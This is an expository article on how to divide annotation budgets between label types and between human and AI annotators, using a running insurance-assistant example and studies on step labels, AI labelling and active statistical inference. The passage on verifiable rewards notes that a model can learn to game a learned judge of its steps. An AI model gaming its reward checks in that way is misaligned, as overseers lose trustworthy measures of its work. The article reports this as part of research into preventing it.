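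The method also depends on correctly guessing which options the reviewer considered. If a hurried reviewer corrects one sentence and leaves the rest, a system that assumes the reviewer considered every possible edit will treat the other sentences as approved. Ratings have a similar problem, because people rate performance relative to what they expected. A reviewer may approve an answer in January and reject an equally good one in June, after the assistant has improved.

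### Demonstrations and comparisons on one budget

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and preference comparisons. They did more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks, from summarisation to school mathematics, with models of under 10 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixes contained mostly comparisons. On three tasks, 5,000 examples that were 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were 75% demonstrations.

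Omitting demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained models often gave an answer with no working, and training on comparisons alone didn't teach them to write out the steps in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on initial demonstrations improved results on mathematics and similar tests by 15–20%.

In most of the experiments, the two forms had the same price. Raghavendra and colleagues cite published prices for human annotation that are also similar, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. The insurance company's rewrites, however, take ten times as long as its comparisons, so its 400 hours are enough for 600 rewrites or 6,000 comparisons. Its assistant also answers in the right format already. Both facts favour spending nearly all the hours on comparisons, with a few rewrites for the kinds of question on which every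 draft is bad.

### A click or a full outline

Some of the clearest measurements come from image segmentation, in which a model assigns each pixel to an object. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) compared four forms of label on a budget of 60 hours, measuring how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones.

| Form | Seconds per image | Images in 60 hours | Score |
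|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the objects present | 20.0 | 10,582 | 29.8% |
| One click per type of object | 22.1 | 9,576 | 42.9% |
| One squiggle per type of object | 34.9 | 6,064 | 40.2% |
| Full outlines | 239.7 | 883 | 22.1% |

Clicks took barely longer than names because annotators spent most of their time, 18.5 seconds per image, confirming which of 20 types of object were absent. Part of the gain from clicks came from software that estimates which pixels belong to an object of any type, which the names-only model in the table didn't use. With all the images labelled, clicks scored 42.7% and names 32.2% when both models used this software, and 35.1% and 29.8% when neither did.

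Mixing label forms did better than any single form on a small budget. Outlining 100 images and clicking on the other 10,482 took about 72 hours and scored 53.1%, while outlining everything took about 705 hours and scored 58.3%. Bearman and colleagues suggest that a few outlines teach the model how far objects extend, after which clicks are enough to show where they are. People tend to click on the same part of an object, which unexpectedly made their clicks less useful. Replacing them with random points on the object raised the score from 42.7% to 46.1%.

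The trade-off has persisted with newer models. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) reports that 109 hours of scribbles gave similar results to 4,463 hours of fine outlines. In *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026), a model trained mainly on boxes drawn around trees was more accurate than a standard model trained on outlines. Its annotation took an estimated 300 hours, compared with 4,311 for the standard model. The 300-hour estimate omits 108 outlines used to tune the method.

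The insurance company's reviewers are like annotators who have already looked for all 20 objects. They spend most of their four minutes reading the policy, so highlighting the misleading sentence as well as giving a verdict would take only a few more seconds.

### Marking the first wrong step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested the value of locating mistakes in mathematical solutions. An outcome label shows only whether a solution is right. For step labels, people marked the steps of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. If there is no answer key, a person judging a solution has to look for a mistake anyway, so recording its position takes little extra work.

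Researchers at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They trained a reward model to predict whether each step was correct, and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. They then chose the highest-scoring of many solutions to each test problem, and the chosen solution was right for 78% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, this method was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

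The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the difference in their results may not be due only to the form of the label. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large step-trained model in place of human annotators. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that both forms gave similar final results on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to scale, since in their own results a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels.

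This advantage is measured per solution rather than per dollar. In mathematics, a computer can check final answers against an answer key, so outcome labels need no human time, but they also reward solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues also used the free outcome labels to choose which solutions people should judge. They favoured solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, so the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In the simulation with smaller models, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Retraining the selecting model along the way made the process unstable and brought no improvement. The insurance company could similarly send reviewers the answers that its classifier rates as sound but that led to successful complaints.

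### Step labels in 2025 and 2026

As models attempt harder problems, step labels take far more time. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of labelled solutions to competition problems, needed 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields. They took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and another 63 to review it. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the set contains 200 solutions to 80 problems, so grading alone took about 300 hours. A set this small is more useful for testing than for training. With step labels, researchers can measure how many real errors an AI checker finds and how many false ones it reports, which they could not do with only a single verdict on each proof.

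Instructions also change what a step label means. The *Hard2Verify* annotators had to mark a step as incorrect if it followed from an incorrect one, even when its own logic was sound. After an early mistake, many later labels added little information. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts mark the first fatal error, which invalidates the proof, and any repairable errors before it. They needn't mark anything after the fatal error, which saves time. Having two types of error also separates a slip in notation from a failed argument, whereas a single "incorrect" label covers both.

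Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to replace them. One approach has a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This measures the step only indirectly, because a model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses logic software to construct solutions with a planted mistake, so the location of the first error is known. The paper also notes that models still struggle to find the first error in a solution.

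*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that trains step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. It warns that a model can learn to game any learned judge of steps used to train it, and proposes fixed programmatic checks where possible. Such checks suit mathematics and code. A program could check the arithmetic in a payout, but not whether a customer would misunderstand the explanation.

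### Reasons, checklists and rules

When a reviewer marks a long answer as misleading, the label doesn't give the classifier any information about which part was responsible. A rationale such as "promises cover for garden walls, which the policy excludes" helps locate the problem and helps a supervisor separate mistakes from real disagreement. A critique lists everything the reviewer found wrong. The company can use it to correct the answer, but parts the critique doesn't mention may also be wrong.

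A rubric turns an expert's standards into a checklist. One for flood questions might ask whether the answer names the right clause, states the excess and avoids promising excluded cover. Ten yes-or-no items could carry up to 10 bits, though fewer in practice because good answers tend to pass most of them together. If an expert took two hours to write the rubric and it cut the time to check each answer from four minutes to three, it would save as much time as it took to write after 120 answers. However, an assistant trained on the rubric may learn to satisfy the list. It would then state the excess where nobody needs it, and it would not be penalised for faults missing from the list.

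A labelling rule applies one judgment to many examples. A reviewer might spend an hour writing a rule that marks an answer as misleading if it contains the word "covered" but doesn't mention the excess. If the rule applies to 2,000 answers and labels 80% of them correctly, it produces 1,600 correct labels in the hour the reviewer would need to judge 15 answers individually.

But the 400 wrong labels would probably have a common cause, such as policies with no excess. Consistent mistakes, unlike scattered ones, would teach the classifier a false pattern. Before using the rule, the company could have reviewers check 50 random answers that fit it. This would take 200 minutes and estimate the rule's accuracy with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. More importantly, it would show what the wrong labels had in common, so the reviewer could add an exception.

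## Dividing the work between human and AI annotators

An AI annotator is usually a language model. Like a labelling rule, it can repeat a single misunderstanding across thousands of labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gives a price of a tenth of a cent per label. At that price, the insurance company could label all 200,000 stored answers for about $200, or perhaps several times that if the model had to read the policy each time. Customer-service workers would need more than 13,000 hours and cost $160,000. The company can use the AI annotator for every answer, people for every answer, or people for selected answers and the AI annotator for the rest.

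### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Suppose the AI annotator mislabels 20% of answers. Its mistakes might be scattered at random, or it might misread one exclusion clause and mislabel every answer that depends on it. Suppose also that the company's classifier gives each answer the majority label of the most similar labelled answers. These similar answers all have the same correct label and depend on the same clauses.

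| Similar labels combined | Classifier's error, scattered mistakes | Classifier's error, shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 20% |

Collecting more labels cancels out mistakes that annotators make independently, but not a mistake that most of them share, such as misreading the same clause.

When mistakes are spread randomly across examples, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the annotator's accuracy. An AI annotator with 80% accuracy needs 2.25 times as many labels as a human reviewer with 95% accuracy. If the reviewer costs 80 cents a label, using AI is cheaper overall when its labels cost less than about 36 cents each. AI labels cost far less than that, so people are rarely the better choice on price alone.

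Using AI for every label suits a company whose AI annotator is usually right and makes scattered mistakes. Using people for every label makes sense when the AI's mistakes follow a pattern the company can't locate, or when the company needs so few labels that AI would save little. Sending selected cases to people works when the AI's mistakes are concentrated in kinds of cases the company can recognise in advance.

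To find out which situation it is in, the company could have reviewers judge 200 random answers that the AI annotator has also labelled. This would take 13 hours and turn up about 40 mistakes. If nearly all of them involved the exclusion clause, reviewers could take over those answers. (Such a sample can also correct a statistic calculated from AI labels, by methods that belong to measurement.)

### Choosing the cases for people

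The simplest routing rule sends people the cases on which the AI annotator is least confident, but the annotator may be confident even when it has misread a clause. Another rule sends people the cases on which models disagree. Ding and colleagues, for example, compare one model's predicted preferences with those of three others. This rule misses any mistake that all the models share.

Both rules also score one case at a time, although the hundredth human label about the exclusion clause is worth less than the first. HyPER, a method from Miranda and colleagues (2025), predicts how a reward model will perform under different mixtures of human and AI labels. The insurance company could apply this idea to its preference comparisons in four steps:

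1. Reviewers and the AI annotator both label the same 1,000 comparisons.
2. The company builds 200 training sets from them, each with human labels for a different random selection of comparisons and AI labels for the rest. It trains a small reward model on each set and tests how often the model agrees with people on other comparisons.
3. It fits a regression that predicts the test score from the kinds of comparison that people labelled, such as the number about exclusions or the number with nearly equal answers.
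4. For a new batch, it predicts the score for many possible divisions of the work, and picks the best one that fits the reviewers' hours.

If the regression predicts that 500 human labels on exclusions would add 4 points of accuracy and 500 on opening hours would add 0.2, the company assigns the exclusions to its reviewers. It learns where human labels help without relying on the AI annotator to identify its own weaknesses. But the first step would take 67 of the company's 400 hours, and the regression can only use features that someone thought to record. A new AI annotator with different weaknesses would require new measurements.

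### 25,000 AI labels for $29

The TikTok study tested whether AI labels can replace human ones in training. The task was to recognise hostility to immigrants in German comments on political parties' accounts. A language model first selected 25,974 comments about immigration from a set of about 278,000, and six crowdworkers then judged 5,000 of these. The researchers used 1,200 comments with at least three judgments each for testing, and the other 3,800, with one judgment each, for training.

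Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, labelled the whole pool. Like the crowdworkers, they judged whether each comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The researchers then fine-tuned four encoders, small language models suited to classification, ten times on each set of labels. The table gives their average macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and weights the two classes equally.

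| Encoder | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 24,774 from Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.730 |

With the same number of labels, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on the crowdworkers' on three encoders and better on the fourth. Using all of GPT-5.2's labels gave better results than the human set on every encoder except german-bert, where the additional labels made the classifier worse. Qwen3.5's labels gave slightly worse results than the crowdworkers' at 3,800 labels and about the same results when all of Qwen3.5's labels were used.

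The paper estimates that GPT-5.2's labels cost about $29 and the 3,800 human ones $316. The $316 is probably too high, because it divides the study's $416 equally among 5,000 comments, although the crowdworkers judged each test comment three or six times. Based on the number of judgments in the main round, the training labels cost about $165. Most of the other $251 paid for the test labels, which a project with AI training labels needs too. Including that $251, the project would cost about $280 with AI training labels and $416 with human ones, a saving of about a third, not the nine tenths implied by the paper's figures. The share saved would be greater in a larger project, because the test set need not grow with the training set.

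The researchers also simulated active learning, starting from 30 labelled comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. They tried entropy, BALD, core-set and BADGE, and none reliably beat random selection, whether the labels came from humans or from either model. Entropy came closest, with the highest score averaged over the rounds in 11 of 12 combinations of encoder and label source, but the margins were small. With human labels, it averaged 0.658 against 0.647 for random selection. The first language model had already removed the irrelevant comments, which left less room to improve on random selection, so the result may not hold for an unfiltered pool.

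The AI annotators made some of the same mistakes. The researchers tried each model in two set-ups, and all four flagged comments about border control 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. A vote among the four would keep this bias. The bias barely affected the overall scores, so a buyer who looked only at those would not notice it.

Clearer instructions removed other biases. When GPT-5.2 was asked a single question for an overall verdict, it flagged 62% of comments on welfare and economic competition. With two separate questions, it flagged 34%, almost exactly the crowdworkers' rate. The crowdworkers also needed two questions, because they agreed little better than chance in a pilot with only one.

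The results are also evidence against routing by confidence, where people check only the cases a classifier is uncertain about. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes. That figure rose to 11–30% for classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on the full set of Qwen3.5's. Routing by confidence would therefore miss a larger share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

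### Google's 10,000-fold reduction

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google Ads divides the work of recognising unsafe advertisements. Taking clickbait as an example, the process has five steps:

1. A language model labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. Software clusters the two groups separately and looks for places where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one.
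3. In each overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many, it prefers pairs that cover more of the collection.
4. Half the process's purpose is testing, so a random split reserves some of the expert labels for that and uses the others to fine-tune the model.
5. The improved model starts the next round. The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it no longer improves.

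The experts see only cases where the model gives similar ads opposite labels. If it labels every ad of some new kind as benign, step 3 will never send one to an expert.

Google compared this process with training on about 100,000 crowd labels, using two small models on two tasks. The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with experts beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

| Task and model size | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
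|---|---|---|
| Easier task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier task, 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder task, 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder task, 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The published experiments used about 220 to 400 times fewer labels and matched or improved the results. The 10,000-fold figure comes from larger production models, for which the post gives no data.

The reduction can't be attributed to selection alone, because Google changed the annotators at the same time. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.8, whereas the crowd labels agreed with the experts' at 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang report that they need labels with a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. The share of unsafe ads in the training data also rose, from about 5% to 40%. To separate these effects, Google would have to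 train on randomly chosen ads with expert labels, and on selected ads with crowd labels.

Selection probably helped. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so 450 random ads would contain four or five clickbait ads, while the selected set contained about 180. But the models trained on crowd labels were also tested on the selected ads, which the process had picked for being confusing. Their scores might have been closer on ordinary ads.

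### Loops without human annotators

Some researchers argue that many projects no longer need people in the loop. *Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the annotators with five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters once people have labelled 50 examples. Each model judges an example several times. A small classifier, trained mainly on the 50 human labels, combines the models' probabilities and consistency into one label.

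The learner then protects itself against wrong labels in two ways. If its own prediction from the previous round disagrees with the new label, it gives that label a lower weight W. It also learns from the classes that all five models consider very unlikely. The loss for each example is

W × (loss on the chosen label) − λ Σ log(1 − p(k)),

where the sum covers the unlikely classes, p(k) is the learner's probability for class k, and λ sets how much the second term counts. On news topics, film reviews, types of question and medical abstracts, Qi and colleagues report performance comparable to that with human labels, and better than with any single model.

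These are standard public datasets, the newest from 2017, so some of the answers may have been in the five models' training data. The TikTok researchers collected new comments partly to reduce this risk. The weighting also has a drawback, because a correct label that contradicts the learner is the kind that could improve it most.

AI systems can also improve without new human labels when something else measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a test of designing machine-learning experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best of at least two human experts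 per task. It used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently and cost roughly a thirtieth as much per run. In this kind of work, the result of each experiment shows whether the model's last idea worked.

The advantage seems smaller in deciding what is worth studying. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

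### Judgments without an answer key

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI models on judgments that no benchmark or experiment could settle. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, but the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence afterward matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. From these, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable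 5, agreed on 60%, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

The comparison favours people somewhat, because the test includes only pairs on which a researcher was confident, and the models had no partner to discuss them with. With 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 points either way. Opus 4.6 had written each group of proposals in answer to a question, and part of the gap arises because the models being tested gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

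Good human labels took about an hour of expert time for each pair in the final test. For each question, four researchers each spent about 18 minutes judging three proposals and 12 minutes discussing them, which comes to about 90 hours for all 45 questions.

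## Choosing labels in order to measure a system

The insurance company also wants to know what share of its assistant's 200,000 stored answers are misleading. The borderline answers it chose for training would distort this estimate, while a random sample would not. The company can also make some answers more likely to be sampled and correct for this in the estimate, which sometimes gives a more accurate result from the same number of labels.

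### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

Suppose the classifier marks 10,000 of 200,000 answers as suspicious, and 4,000 of these are misleading. Of the other 190,000 answers, 6,000 are misleading, so the true rate is 5%. Reviewers judge 300 random answers from each group. On average, they find 120 misleading answers in the first group and 9.5 in the second, so 22% of the 600 answers they judge are misleading.

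Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias by counting each judged answer as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A suspicious answer had a 3% chance, so it counts as 33 answers, while any other answer had a 0.16% chance and counts as 633. The weighted totals are 4,000 and 6,000, which gives the correct rate of 5%.

To see why this works in general, let y be 1 for a misleading answer and 0 for a sound one, let π be the answer's chance of selection, and let ξ be 1 if reviewers judge it and 0 if they don't. For a pool of N answers, the estimate is

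(1/N) Σ ξy/π.

Since ξ equals 1 with probability π, its average value is π. The average value of ξy/π is therefore πy/π = y, so the average value of the whole estimate is the true rate. Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator in 1952.

Every answer's chance of being chosen for labelling must be known and above zero, so weights can't correct a sample taken from the top of a ranking. Very small chances are allowed but risky. An answer chosen with a chance of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 answers, so if it turns out to be misleading, that one answer adds 5 percentage points to the estimate.

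An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. The standard error in this example is 0.97 points, while 600 answers drawn at random from the whole pool would give 0.89. The company used so many labels on suspicious answers that too few were left for the other 190,000.

### An AI estimate corrected by people

The AI annotator can judge all 200,000 answers. Suppose it flags 8% of them, which is too many. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels to measure how far the AI is off. If f is the AI's verdict on an answer, the estimate is

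(average of f over the pool) + (average of y − f over the answers people judged).

Suppose reviewers judge 600 random answers and find 30 misleading ones, while the AI flagged 48 of the same 600. The correction is (30 − 48)/600, or −3 percentage points, which brings the estimate down to 5%. The AI's errors enter the original estimate and the correction with opposite signs, so they cancel on average. The reviewers' errors remain, because the method treats their verdicts as the truth.

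When the pool is much larger than the sample of n labels, the variance of this estimate is about Var(y − f)/n, compared with Var(y)/n without the AI. Suppose the AI misses one in five misleading answers and wrongly flags 4.2% of sound ones. It then agrees with reviewers on 95% of answers, but using it makes the estimate slightly less precise, because Var(y − f) is 0.0491 and Var(y) is 0.0475.

A later version multiplies the AI's verdicts by a number λ. With a large pool, the best λ is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), which is 0.49 here. If the reviewers' sample happens to contain 9% flagged answers instead of 8%, it probably contains too many misleading ones as well, so the method subtracts 0.49 percentage points from the estimate. The variance falls to 0.0299/n, which makes 600 labels as precise as 953 without the AI. If the AI's verdicts were useless, the best λ would be zero and the estimate would use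 only the human labels.

### Active statistical inference

Prediction-powered inference still draws the human labels at random. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, select more of them where the AI is likely to be wrong, and add weights to correct for this:

(1/N) Σ [ f + (y − f) ξ/π ].

An answer that nobody judges contributes the AI's verdict. If the AI rates an answer as sound (0), but a reviewer selected to check it with a 2% chance finds it misleading (1), the answer contributes 0 + 1/0.02 = 50, because it represents itself and about 49 similar mistakes that nobody checked. If all answers have the same chance of selection, the formula becomes prediction-powered inference.

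The variance is

(1/N) ( Var(y) + E[ (y − f)² (1/π − 1) ] ).

The second term is largest where the AI makes big errors and π is small. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, √E[(y − f)² | x].

The company doesn't know these errors in advance, so it has to estimate them. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès make π proportional to 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted probability of a "yes". Uncertainty sampling ranks examples by the same score, but here the score sets the probability of selection. An answer with p = 0.52 is 16 times as likely to be selected as one with p = 0.97. If the probabilities are accurate and f is the likelier label, the AI is wrong 48% of the time on the first answer and 3% of the time on the second. The square roots of these figures differ by a factor of only 4, so the rule concentrates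 labels on uncertain answers more than it should.

The confidence interval remains valid even if the AI is inaccurate. A 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N terms in the sum. Each term has the right average because the company sets π and so knows it exactly. The terms are also independent, so the average of many of them is close to normally distributed. The AI's mistakes spread the terms out, which widens the interval but doesn't shift it. But the AI must not have trained on the labels used to correct it, since its errors on those would be unusually small.

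In a sequential version, the model retrains as labels arrive, so the terms are no longer independent. But the method fixes the model's prediction and the chance of selection before each new label arrives, so each term still has the correct expected value given the earlier data. A version of the central limit theorem for such sequences then justifies the confidence interval, as long as the model and the selection rule stabilize and no single term dominates the sum. The guarantees for both versions are approximate and improve with sample size.

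Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election about the candidates' messaging, on census records, and on protein data. The table shows how many fewer labels the method needed for intervals of the same width.

| Quantity estimated | Saving against random human labels alone | Saving against prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
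| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

The last column shows the effect of selection alone. For three of the four quantities, most of the total saving came from the predictions. The models that predicted approval and income were trained on half of the available data, and the budget excludes those labels. When the survey model started from 10 labelled responses and was never retrained, selection could do worse than prediction-powered inference. When the model was retrained after every 100 new responses, selection saved about 30–35%.

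### Splitting labels between groups

Often the company can only sort its answers into groups and decide how many labels each group gets. Let W be a group's share of the pool, σ the standard deviation of the residuals y − f in that group, and n its number of labels. The variance of the overall estimate is

W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂.

Adding one label to a group reduces that group's term by about W²σ²/n². In the best split, this reduction is the same for both groups, since otherwise moving a label from one to the other would help. Each group's number of labels should therefore be proportional to its Wσ. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

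Suppose two groups are equally large, with residual standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, and the company can afford 100 labels. The rule gives 20 to the first group and 80 to the second:

- 20/80 split: 0.25 × (0.01/20 + 0.16/80) = 0.000625
- 50/50 split: 0.25 × (0.01/50 + 0.16/50) = 0.00085

An even split would need 136 labels to match the lower variance.

The rule also shows what went wrong with the suspicious answers. Without AI verdicts, σ is the standard deviation of y itself, and the rule assigns only 77 of the 600 labels to the suspicious group. This allocation lowers the standard error from 0.97 points to 0.78. A simple random sample would need 784 labels to reach the same standard error.

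When labels cost different amounts in different groups, the number bought in each group should be proportional to Wσ/√c, where c is the cost of one label. Suppose the company has $100, and labels cost $1 in the easier group and $4 in the harder one. The best split is about 11 labels from the easier group and 22 from the harder one, which gives a variance of 0.00203. Buying 20 of each gives 0.00213, so the rule saves less than 5% of the money needed for the same precision. Keeping the old ratio of one to four would be no better than an even split. Favouring the hard cases gains much less when they are also the expensive ones, as may well be true of borderline answers.

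AI verdicts can also differ in cost. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose which AI models to consult for each case and the probability that a person checks the result, within a single budget. This can narrow the confidence intervals, though the gain depends on the models' prices and error patterns.

When the company wants separate estimates for several tasks, the split of labels should also depend on how important accuracy is on each task. If w is that importance, a task's share of the labels should be proportional to √(wσ²/c). With equal costs, making the easier of the two groups above four times as important would change the split from 20/80 to 33/67.

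The best split also depends on the quantity the company wants to estimate. Suppose 5% of answers are misleading in one group and 50% in another group of equal size. Without AI verdicts, the best split for estimating the overall rate puts about 30% of the labels in the first group and 70% in the second. The split is reversed for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a misleading answer in the two groups, because a small error in a rate near zero changes the odds by a large proportion. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) therefore learns a labelling rule for each target quantity, including how steeply the chance of selection should rise with uncertainty. Ma and Candès used this method on chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. The estimate was about as accurate as one from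 nearly three times as many randomly chosen human labels.

### Savings in surveys and tests of language models

Neyman allocation requires the residual standard deviations, which are unknown before labelling. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that learns them during labelling. It assigns each new label to the task where it could reduce the error most per unit of cost, using an optimistic estimate that favours tasks with few labels so far. On synthetic data, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an even split to reach the same accuracy.

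Ye and colleagues used a language model to predict people's answers to 68 questions from a real survey of more than 2,000 people, then used human answers to correct the predicted average for each question. Their method of dividing the human answers among the questions saved at most 4.5% compared with an even split. The residual variance differed tenfold between the easiest and hardest questions, but most questions were closer together than that. With the reported spread, even an allocation based on the true variances would save only about 10% if all questions had the same cost and importance. The method saved at most 6.9% compared with an even split that didn't use AI predictions, so the predictions themselves added little.

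Active testing estimates a model's error rate on a fixed set of test questions by selecting which ones to label. Earlier methods based each question's chance of selection on the uncertainty of a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the one under test. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduced the computation by putting labelled examples in a fixed surrogate's prompt instead of retraining it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to models that write out full answers, but it did no better than random sampling. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the tested model. Those questions had small chances of selection and therefore very large weights in the estimate.

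Liu and colleagues use groups instead:

1. A smaller model answers each question ten times.
2. The method sorts questions into five groups by how much the meaning of the ten answers varies.
3. It assigns labels to each group in proportion to N_h × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where N_h is the group's size and p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
4. It draws questions at random within each group, and weights each group's error rate by its size.

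Across four sets of questions on academic subjects, science and images, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling to reach the same precision. With 70 labels, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28%.

Under the formula in step 3, no group's sampling rate can be more than 1.67 times another's, because √(p(1 − p)) is never above 0.5. Much of the gain may therefore come from grouping similar questions, which stops a sample from containing too many hard ones by chance. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting similarly, by using AI scores to organise a simple human sample. More elaborate corrections are worth adding only if they improve the result once the full cost of the evaluation is included.

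### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

If the company confused its two groups and gave 80 labels to the easier one and 20 to the harder one, the variance would be 0.00203. Its 100 labels would then give only as much precision as 42 labels split evenly. The confidence interval would still be valid but much wider.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports the same problem in the election survey data. When the model had trained on little data, selecting people by its uncertainty gave less accurate estimates than selecting them at random. A few people had such small chances of selection that their weights dominated the result.

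Li and colleagues' solution is to mix the two rules. In the simplest version, the chance of selection is

(1 − ρ) × (chance from the uncertainty score) + ρ × (equal chance for everyone).

The method estimates the model's errors from existing or early labels, then picks the ρ with the lowest predicted variance. Those error estimates may also be wrong, so the method allows for the worst case within a set margin, which moves ρ towards equal chances. In the survey, the mixture was more accurate than either rule alone. With enough data, it is provably no worse than either if the method's estimate of the best ρ converges to the true value, but there is no such guarantee for small samples.

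### The limit on AI judges

AI verdicts are least helpful for measuring systems that are better than the judge. When such a system correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, made improved versions of Claude Sonnet by correcting some of its wrong answers, then graded all versions against GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 was 84% accurate, but the improved versions ranked below the original.

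Human labels can correct this bias, but Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many of them the judge can replace. If ρ now stands for the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, n human labels plus any number of AI verdicts are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

human labels alone. When the judge agrees with people no more often than the system is right, and at least half the time, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed.

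The insurance company's AI annotator is an example of this. The assistant is right 95% of the time and the annotator agrees with reviewers on 95% of answers, so the annotator makes mistakes as often as the assistant does. Even if the annotator caught every misleading answer, it could also flag as many sound ones, so half its flags would be wrong. In that case, each human label would be worth 1.9 labels collected without the annotator. With the mix of misses and false flags described earlier, each would be worth 1.6. An annotator that called every answer sound would also agree with reviewers 95% of the time, but it would save no labels.

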